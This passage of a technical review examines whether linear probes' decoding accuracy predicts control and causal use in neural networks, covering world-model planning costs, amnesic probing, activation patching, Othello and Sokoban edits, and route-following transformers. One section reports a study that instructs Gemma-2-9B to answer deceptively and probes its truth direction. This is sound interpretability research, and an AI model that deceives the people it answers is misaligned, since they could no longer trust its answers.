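This experiment gives better evidence that learning the state can help control than the correlations do, because the researchers changed the training and saw the result. But the combined loss also gave the encoder many extra labels from the simulator, and extra training targets can help a network for other reasons, such as by reducing overfitting. Researchers could test for this by training on targets unrelated to the task, such as the lighting alone, and seeing whether success rises as much. The experiment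 also doesn't test the separate question of whether a probe can pick the best of several existing encoders. For instance, adding the state loss helped CLIP less than it helped ViT, yet CLIP still made the better policy.

### What a larger study would need

Träuble and colleagues tested 240 encoders, all from one family, while Dong and colleagues tested a more varied set of only nine. A study with a large and varied set of encoders could settle whether decoding accuracy predicts task performance, at least for robot manipulation in simulation.

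If the true correlation is around 0.7, 50 encoders would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.82, and about 130 would narrow it to 0.60 to 0.78. The encoders would have to come from many families. A hundred checkpoints of the same network would behave more like a small sample, and could produce a high correlation just because both scores rise during training. Including some very bad encoders can also easily produce a high overall figure, so the researchers should report the correlation within each family and among the best encoders. That last figure matters because a developer usually has to choose between several good candidates, which can perform differently at control even when their probe scores are almost the same.

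Researchers testing whether decoding accuracy predicts task performance would need to fix the state variables and the probe before seeing any success rates, then train policies by both imitation and reinforcement learning, with frozen and fine-tuned encoders. Some tasks should depend on only a small part of the state, because bisimulation theory predicts that a full-state probe will fail on those tasks. The study should also compare the probe with simple alternatives, such as encoder size, a reward probe, and a few-shot evaluation with enough test episodes.

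A developer choosing an encoder may find a correlation less useful than knowing how much task success they would lose by picking the one with the best probe score. Dong and colleagues list repeated measurements of both probe score and success rate on MetaWorld for four encoders. Of these, ResNet-18 had the best probe score and a success rate of 62.9%. ViT had the highest success rate, 65.0%, so a developer who relied on the probe would lose 2.1 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for one who chose CLIP.

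At 30 hours per policy, running 130 encoders once on MetaWorld would take about 3,900 hours on one graphics card, or about five days on 32 cards. Larger encoders, more settings and repeated seeds would multiply that several times. The experiment would require a lot of computation for a university group but not for a large laboratory, and it would show whether others can safely skip most of these runs.

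## Representations that decode equally well but differ in control

Suppose the state of an environment is a position (x, y), the goal is (0, 0), and an encoder outputs the vector (x, 10y). A linear probe recovers both variables perfectly by dividing the second number by 10, so this encoder gets the highest possible probe score. Now suppose a latent planner has two candidate plans:

| Plan | Final state | True distance to goal | Distance in the representation |
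|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |

Plan B ends closer to the goal, but the planner picks plan A because it compares distances between vectors. The mistake comes from the scale of the numbers in those vectors, which a probe learns to adjust but the planner uses unchanged. The encoder has lost no information, and the predictor makes no errors.

An encoder can also store the important variables on too small a scale. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove that this can make distances almost useless. (JEPAs are models that predict representations instead of images, and LeWorldModel is one.) Their construction has n independent Gaussian numbers. Of these, k are the state variables multiplied by a factor α, and the rest are irrelevant and have a variance of 1. A linear probe recovers the state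 exactly for any α above zero, but the correlation between squared distances in the representation and in the state is

r = 1 / √(1 + (n − k) / (k · α⁴)),

which goes to zero as α shrinks. With 192 numbers and a two-dimensional state, r is about 0.03 when α is 0.5. It is only 0.10 even when α is 1, because 190 irrelevant numbers drown out the two that matter. LeWorldModel's training pushes its vectors to spread out equally in all 192 directions, so this problem could well affect real models.

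Hu and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the two kinds of distance on pairs of held-out images. On Push-T it was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM, although probes recovered most of the relevant state accurately from both. But useful distances don't guarantee good planning either. In the same study, DINO-WM succeeded on Push-T 51.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for LeWorldModel. DINO-WM's prediction error was about eight times as large.

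### Information sufficiency and decision-metric alignment

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* names the two properties that come apart in the example. A representation has information sufficiency if probes can predict the task's variables from it with an error below some chosen limit. It has decision-metric alignment if the planner's cost puts every pair of candidate plans in the same order as their real outcomes:

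c_lat(i) < c_lat(j) exactly when c_real(i) < c_real(j).

Here c_lat(i) is the distance between the goal vector and the final vector that the model predicts for plan i, and c_real(i) is the distance between the goal state and the state the plan actually reaches. Only the order of the plans matters, because the cross-entropy method keeps those with the lowest c_lat, regardless of how much lower it is.

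To measure alignment, the researchers take a start and a goal from a held-out episode and draw 64 random action sequences. They score each sequence with the model, score it again by running it in the simulator, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The average over 30 start–goal pairs is the "Plan-Real Spearman". Unlike the matched-candidate test of Min and colleagues, this measure doesn't separate the encoder's faults from the predictor's.

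The paper also works out when the planner is certain to rank two plans correctly. Suppose the predicted final vector is never more than ε away from the encoding f(s) of the real final state s. Suppose also that the encoder stretches every distance d by a factor between μ and L:

μ · d(s, s′) ≤ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ ≤ L · d(s, s′)

By the triangle inequality, the planner's cost then lies within

μ · c_real − ε ≤ c_lat ≤ L · c_real + ε.

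Plan i is certain to rank ahead of plan j if the highest possible cost of i is below the lowest possible cost of j, which means

μ · c_real(j) > L · c_real(i) + 2ε.

In the example, μ is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0, so the guarantee covers only pairs in which one plan ends more than ten times as far from the goal as the other. It doesn't cover plans A and B, because A ends only three times as far away as B. A linear probe can undo this stretching, so the ratio L/μ can't be inferred from its score. The guarantee also weakens during the search, because the surviving candidates end at increasingly similar distances from the goal. The researchers don't estimate μ, L or ε for any trained model. When they tested a statistical version of the condition on Push-T, the measured agreement was much better than the condition guaranteed.

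### Four variants with the same probe scores

The main experiment trained four variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T, each for one pass through the data. The variants differ in the extra prediction tasks used to train the encoder. "Inverse-only" is trained to infer the agent's action from the representations before and after it. DA-LeWM is also trained to predict the demonstrator's next actions from the current and goal representations. "All-heads" adds estimates of reward and value, but a coding mistake gave it the wrong coordinates for these, so its result is hard to interpret.

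| Variant | State probe, R² | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Judged by the state probes alone, these encoders look equal, yet the best variant reached the goal nearly twice as often as the worst. The gap is wide partly because training was short. After ten passes, DA-LeWM had a success rate of 98.7%, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues report for LeWorldModel, so its advantage may come largely from learning faster.

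Alignment explains only part of the differences in success rate. LeWorldModel has the lowest rank correlation and the lowest success rate, but the other three have almost the same correlation, and their success rates differ by up to 29 percentage points. Inverse-only, with a correlation of 0.420, succeeded 64.0% of the time, while DA-LeWM, at 0.412, succeeded 92.7% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because another run of DA-LeWM, with three times the weight on the goal-related task, reached 89.3%. Rankings late in the search don't separate the variants either, since the correlation among the planner's final 30 candidates was close to zero for all four.

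One possible reason is that the real cost is the plain distance over seven simulator coordinates, with positions on a canvas 512 units wide and the block's angle in radians. Turning the block halfway round therefore counts about as much as moving it three units, although success requires an angle within 20 degrees of the goal. The Plan-Real Spearman barely depends on whether the planner ranks angles correctly, so a variant could get much better at ranking them without visibly changing the correlation.

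### LeWorldModel in Two-Room

Maes and colleagues had already found a similar mismatch in Two-Room, where an agent has to pass through a door in a dividing wall. Linear probes recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, but the agent reached its goal in 87% of episodes with LeWorldModel and 97% with PLDM. With DINO-WM it reached the goal every time, even though a linear probe recovered its position less accurately.

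Maes and colleagues suggest that the training objective is poorly suited to such a simple environment. In an appendix, they also attribute the gap to "other factors such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure itself", since the probes are equally good.

Later work points to the planning procedure, and specifically to its cost. Cheung (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, fine-tuned a world model of this type and compared its prediction error with its planning success. On Two-Room, a 93% reduction in the error changed the success rate by −0.7 points. (On Push-T, a 40% reduction raised it by 4.9 points, so prediction does matter on some tasks.)

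Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, used a reproduction of LeWorldModel to directly test the planning objective, which is the distance between representation vectors. The reproduction reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. A linear probe predicted the agent's position with an R² of 0.992. But the distance between two vectors stopped rising once the true positions were about 80 units apart, and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. A planner can therefore reduce this distance by moving the agent away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

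Singh then froze the encoder and predictor and changed only the cost. One replacement used a linear probe to decode the predicted final position and the goal position, and measured the distance between them. The other was a small network trained on recorded episodes to estimate how many steps apart two images were, without any position labels. The success rates for goals 100 steps away, over 50 episodes, were:

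| Cost | Singh's reproduction | Weights released by Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between vectors | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The representation already contained the information, and the planner could use it once the cost function made it available. The step estimate probably did best on the reproduction because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, whereas the squared distance between vectors was 4% lower. On the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate, the step estimate did much worse than the decoded positions. Singh attributes this to the small network having to work from predicted vectors that differ from real encodings, a difference that affects a linear probe less.

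These results come from one environment and one training run per network, but others have found similar results. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports that distances flatten in Two-Room for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM over three training seeds. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) leaves LeWorldModel unchanged and measures distance as the shortest path through a graph of neighbouring training vectors. At the farthest goals tested, this raised success from 27% to 95% in Two-Room and from 81% to 100% in Reacher, again without state labels.

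### Distance and reachability

A wall also creates a problem for a cost based on perfectly decoded positions, because two points on either side of it can be close together even though the agent may need many steps to get from one to the other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, call plans that end near the goal vector without real progress towards the goal "latent shortcuts". To discourage them, they trained LeWorldModel with an extra network that estimates whether an agent can get from one representation to another within h steps.

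The labels come from recorded episodes. If the agent reached the second state 12 steps after the first, the pair counts as reachable for h = 15 and unreachable for h = 5. Because the same pair appears with both labels, the network can't rely only on whether two images come from the same episode. The labels can be wrong when there is a shorter route that no recorded agent took. The researchers also trained the predictor to look several steps ahead.

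On a task called Wall, success rose from 52.8%, for a LeWorldModel given the same amount of extra training, to 83.6%. In Two-Room it rose from 88.8% to 98.0%. On Push-T, which has no obstacles, it hardly changed (91.2% and 90.8%).

Part of the gain came from using the reachability estimate during planning. In a separate comparison where the planner used only the ordinary distance between vectors, the new training still raised success from 52.8% to 74.8% on Wall and from 84.8% to 93.2% in Two-Room. Reachability training alone gave most of the improvement in Two-Room, raising success to 92.4%. On Wall, it raised success to only 60.0%, while training the predictor to predict further ahead raised it to 69.6%, so the distance measure was not the only weakness there.

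### When the worse outcome gets the lower cost

*PhyLatent* traces a failure of this kind to a single decision. The researchers took an episode in which LeWorldModel failed to move a cube to its goal, restored the simulator to the moment of planning, and ran both the original plan and an alternative that the planner had considered earlier in its search. The original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away, within the 4 cm that counts as success. The researchers then encoded the real final images, so the predictor played no part in the comparison. The failed outcome got a lower cost (207.37) than the successful one (345.24).

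The vector describes the whole scene, so a difference in the robot's pose might have outweighed the cube's position. That seems unlikely, because the successful outcome was also physically closer to the goal on a combined measure that included the gripper (0.473 against 2.026). In another failed episode, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, but the predictor's errors reversed the order.

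The researchers chose these cases from failed episodes, so they don't show how common the problem is. A broader test compared each of many images of the cube task with one image from the physically nearest quarter of a reference set and one from the farthest quarter. LeWorldModel placed the far image at least as close as the near one in 45.5% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. With the training that *PhyLatent* proposes, the figure was 32.8%. The test scales all vectors to the same length, which the planner doesn't do.

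Training an encoder to make the state easier to decode does not reliably improve planning, which suggests that planning needs more than decodable information. In *PhyLatent*, training LeWorldModel to also predict the state raised success by 11 points on Cube and 13 in Two-Room but lowered it by 15 in Reacher and nearly 2 on Push-T.

Hu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, using the same state labels in two ways. One version of LeWorldModel had to predict the state from its representation. The other, called SCALE, had to make distances between its vectors correlate with distances between the states. The success rates, averaged over two training runs and five search budgets, were:

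| Task | LeWorldModel | Trained to predict the state | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

Training the encoder to predict the state made the state highly decodable but left the distances about as poorly aligned as before. On Push-T and Cube, the state was even more decodable than with SCALE. The training still helped on four of the five tasks, so decodability is relevant. SCALE did better on every task except Push-T, and the difference was largest in Two-Room.

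### Whether a trained policy has the same problem

A defender of glass-box evaluation can reply that all these failures involve a planner that uses raw distances. A policy trained on (x, 10y) can learn a weight ten times smaller for the second number, just as a probe does. On this view, the probe score correctly measures the information available in the representation, and the planner uses it poorly. Singh's results support this reply, since a cost function built from a linear probe raised success from 26% to 88%. Dong and colleagues also used trained policies when they found correlations between probe scores and success.

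The reply assumes that the policy learner will find the right weights, which can be slow. When gradient descent trains a linear model with squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the input in that direction. If x and y each have a variance of 1, the two numbers in (x, 10y) have variances of 1 and 100. A step size of 0.01 fits the second number in one step but reduces the error for the first by only 1% per step, so halving that error takes 69 steps. Rescaling each number to the same variance solves the problem here, but generally not when an encoder mixes the variables together. Such difficulties can matter. In Arnold and Sha's jumping game, PPO failed to learn the game even though a linear model could read the best action perfectly from the frozen encoder.

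Li and colleagues also tested trained policies on a set of robot manipulation tasks, replacing the planner with a network that learned to output actions directly. Mean success was 71.2% with LeWorldModel's encoder and 81.2% with the encoder from their reachability training. So their training helped even when nothing used raw distances. However, both encoders kept learning along with the policy, and the improvement may have come from better information in the representation as well as a better arrangement of it.

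### An experiment to settle the question

The cleanest test would change the raw distances between representations without changing what can be decoded from them with a linear probe. Researchers could multiply a frozen encoder's output by an invertible matrix M that stretches some directions, then adapt the predictor by applying M⁻¹ before it and M after it. Every linear probe without a penalty on large weights would get exactly the same score as before, and the predictions would be equally accurate once M was undone.

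They would then train policies on the stretched representations, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, and run the usual planner for comparison. If stretching hurt the planner but not the policies, the failure would be limited to methods that use raw distances. If the policies also got worse, or needed much more data, even a perfect probe score would not fully predict how well an agent can learn from a representation.

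A second experiment should use encoders that differ for natural reasons, such as the four Push-T variants in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. Researchers would freeze each encoder, replace the distance between vectors with a learned cost, and separately train a policy that receives the current and goal representations. If the 43-point gap between the variants nearly disappeared under both, the defenders of decoding would be right about these encoders. If the gap remained for the trained policies, the encoders would have to differ in some way that affects control but that the state probes don't detect. Detecting a remaining gap of 10 points would take about six runs per variant, given a standard deviation of six points between training runs.

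Singh has already done the planning half of this for Two-Room on a four-core laptop, but did not train any policies on the frozen representations.

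## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A planner that compares vectors by distance uses every number in them, and the distance formula shows how much each one counts. A trained policy has no such formula, and it may rely heavily on a decodable variable or not use it at all. The probe's score is the same either way because researchers fit the probe without regard to the rest of the network.

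Information about a variable can be present in a representation, be easy to read, or affect what the network does. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Suppose a representation holds two numbers, a and b, and the network's output is 3a + 0·b. A linear probe can recover b perfectly, but changing b doesn't affect the output. A network can also use information that a linear probe can't read, such as the product of a and b. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the representation and measure the effect on the output.

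### Removing the decoded direction

One approach is to delete the variable and measure the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT, which predicts words. They took the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors.
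2. Remove whatever the classifier relies on. If it relies on one direction w of length 1, each vector h becomes h′ = h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the cleaned vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier scores within a point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the cleaned vectors to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

They added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the true property back to the network as an extra input and retrains the prediction layer, to check that the missing property explains the damage. (They call this second control selectivity, but it is not Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

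Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The other results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
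| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

BERT uses information about parts of speech, because removing it hurts word prediction far more than removing random directions does, and restoring it repairs the damage. BERT doesn't seem to use phrase boundaries at the layer tested. A probe for the start of a phrase is right 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but deleting that information doesn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it.

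That conclusion, however, depends on the input. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was close to zero. With only six properties, a true correlation of 0.7 in either direction would be compatible with the data. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a good probe score doesn't mean the network uses the property.

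### Copying activations from another input

Activation patching replaces part of what a network computes for one input with the corresponding part for another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a vision transformer that counts objects. The network cuts each image into patches and keeps one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector that supplies the answer. The vectors exchange information in each of its 12 layers. The images showed 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles, and the network counted them without error.

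A typical test goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source image with two objects, and save the vectors from every layer.
2. Run it on a target image that lacks one of the objects, so that it answers 1.
3. At one layer, overwrite one vector in the target run with the corresponding vector from the source run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer changes to 2.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the total count from single vectors:

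| Vector copied | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing object's patch | Early | Low | Yes |
| Patch of an object in both images | Middle | Rising, but below 90% | Yes |
| Patch of an object in both images | Final | Above 90% | No |
| Summary vector | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| Summary vector | Final | About 90% or more | Yes |

Surprisingly, copying the vector of a middle-layer patch switches the answer to the source image's count, even though the patch shows an object that is already in the target image. The vector must carry some trace of the total, although a probe can't read it accurately. Tests with more objects fit this explanation. When the source image had three objects and the target one, copying the shared object's vector raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

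In the final layers, a probe can easily read the count from the object patches, but the network's answer no longer depends on it there. This is partly because the network is designed so that, after the last exchange of information, a patch can't pass anything to the summary vector and so can't affect the answer. For the summary vector in the middle layers, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers are still writing new information into it, which would override the copied count.

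The same patterns appeared in 20 image pairs, all with one trained network and very simple images. This shows that either property can occur without the other, but not how often that happens.

### Which part of a probe's direction matters

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features that best match it may not be responsible for the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a direction that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to each statement. The direction separated the two kinds of statement almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.98). Removing it flipped 18.1% of the answers, so it affected the model's behaviour, but most answers stayed the same.

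To look inside the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of 16,384. Feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the input. If w holds the probe's weights, the probe's output is roughly

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ · (w·dᵢ).

Ranking features by |w·dᵢ|, their alignment with the probe, can miss important ones because it ignores how strongly they fire. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a typical strength of 2 contributes 0.6.

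The researchers removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's output, including strength | 17.6% |
| High in both alignment and the output's sensitivity to them | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the most aligned features had less effect, even though it took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the set whose removal flipped 12.1% of answers. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown, but they also didn't make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

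This result comes from one model, one layer and one task. It shows that a probe can help find the features that drive an answer, but the probe's weights alone don't reliably identify them.

### Concept hierarchies in language models

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared reading and use across four models and five subjects, with facts such as "Paris is part of France". They extracted a direction v for each parent concept and scored how often the directions identified the right parent. Then they edited the representation of "Paris" at every layer,

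h ← h + β‖h‖ · (v_Germany − v_France),

where β sets the strength, and counted the edit as a success if the model now gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

For organisms, the directions identified the right parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. But edits succeeded 65% of the time in Llama and only 12% in Qwen. For research topics, decoding accuracy was between 53% and 69%, but edits succeeded at most 19% of the time in any of the four models.

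Qwen3 14B must use what it knows about organisms somehow, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the facts that the models could already answer correctly. The low figure means that these directions are a poor way to control that knowledge. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, a mapping learned on one subject often decoded another fairly well, but edits based on it worked much less often. So even a probe that generalizes may have found something other than what drives the output.

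When an edit worked, its effects could spread consistently to related facts. After the researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia, without separate edits for either.

### Editing the board in Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case in which a decoded state turned out to affect behaviour. The researchers trained a small language model to predict a legal next move in the board game Othello, in which players flip the opposing discs that they trap between their own. Its only input was lists of moves. After the model was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

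Multilayer probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. To test whether the model used this information about the board, the researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

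After the edit, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A model that had only memorized common sequences of moves would be unlikely to do this.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why linear probes had failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black to move is +1 and White to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute. When they trained the probe to predict "mine" and "yours" instead, its accuracy rose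 from about 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simpler, since they could add the probe's direction to the activations. This gave 0.10 errors per position when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

The model's internal board only partly explains how it plays. In the second half of a game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

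Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. This adds to the evidence that such models encode the board, but the evidence that they use this encoding comes from the editing experiments.

### Editing an agent's plan in Sokoban

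In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on an agent that acts to earn rewards, unlike the Othello models, which predict moves without trying to win. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It has a three-layer recurrent network and no explicit world model. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

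The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These describe the agent's future behaviour, so the probes decode a plan rather than the hidden state of the environment. They did much better than probes trained on the raw board.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where it begins. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

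| Layer | Agent's path, probe's directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe's directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently acts on the plan that the probes decode. A control is necessary because pushes of similar size in random directions sent the agent along the long path about 30% of the time, though this rate varied widely between sets of directions. Box edits worked much better in the third layer than in the first, but probe scores varied little between layers and so would have been a poor guide to which layer to edit.

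### Objections to interventions

An edit can push activations outside the range in which the network normally works, and that alone may make the network behave oddly. Testing random directions of the same length only partly controls for this, because a decoded direction may carry more of the activation than a random one, so removing it does more damage. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore matched their controls for the amount removed. They deleted the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both, and tested the model on text alone. In the matched comparison, accuracy fell by 15.2 points more on a spatial task than on a logic task. For the matched control directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points.

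Even an edit that produces the intended answer may not work the way the network normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a later computation has to treat the edited value as the new state. A model trained to track a changing state, with supervision on the intermediate steps, passed this test by applying the next operation to the edited value. The Othello edits meet a similar standard, because the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Common steering methods failed the stricter test. They could produce the right answer without recreating the activation that the model normally has when it gives that answer.

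Removal can also destroy other information. If two variables lie along directions whose cosine is 0.8, removing one leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the other's squared length. The damage is worse when a property takes up many directions. To remove grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing as many random directions also ruined word prediction, and restoring the dependency information brought accuracy back to only 73.8%. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%, so that test couldn't show whether BERT uses dependencies.

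An intervention can have no effect even when the network uses the information. Linear removal leaves nonlinear traces, and a network may hold the same information in two places. Patching one place at a time can miss how the two work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, patched pairs of sites in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they expected between the two sites was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both at once.

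The edit may also target something other than what the probe reads. Okcu and colleagues used a probe on activations from the last 12 tokens of a language-model agent's reasoning to predict how decisive its next action would be, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Pushing the activations towards a particular action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another run redirected the action in 20.8% of cases, so the activations do influence the action. But the pushes were meant to change which action the agent chose, not how decisive it was, so their failure doesn't show that the agent ignores what the probe read.

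*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for the robot policy OpenVLA. A probe could read the target object from the policy's activations, but patching those activations in 100 examples had little effect on the robot's movements. The paper reasonably interprets this as weak transfer to the actions, not as proof that the policy does not use the information.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers can also test whether a network uses what a probe can read by changing the history and observing the output, without altering the activations. A network that relies on the current state should treat any two histories that lead to that state alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on transformers trained to give directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence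 gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with perturbed street lengths, and a third from random walks.

The test for a shared state works like this:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination.
2. Pick two different routes that reach the intersection on the way to that destination.
3. Find the continuations that the model accepts after each route, meaning those in which every turn has a probability above 1%.
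4. Count the model as correct only if the two sets match, because the same streets are open either way.

A second test takes two different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The results, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe for current intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart (recall) |
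|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Perturbed shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe recovers the right intersection more than 90% of the time from all three models, but two of the models almost never treat different routes to the same place alike. As in the tiger task, a probe can't detect whether a network also keeps irrelevant history.

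The legal-turn test is even weaker. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Their test is strict, since one continuation that crosses the 1% threshold after only one of the routes counts as a failure. But the failures had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%. When they replaced 10%, the figure fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of the turns.

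They ran the same tests on two of the Othello models from the 2022 study. The model trained on random legal games did well and played almost perfectly after they forced changes to its moves. The model trained on championship games failed to recognize most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as they forced such changes.
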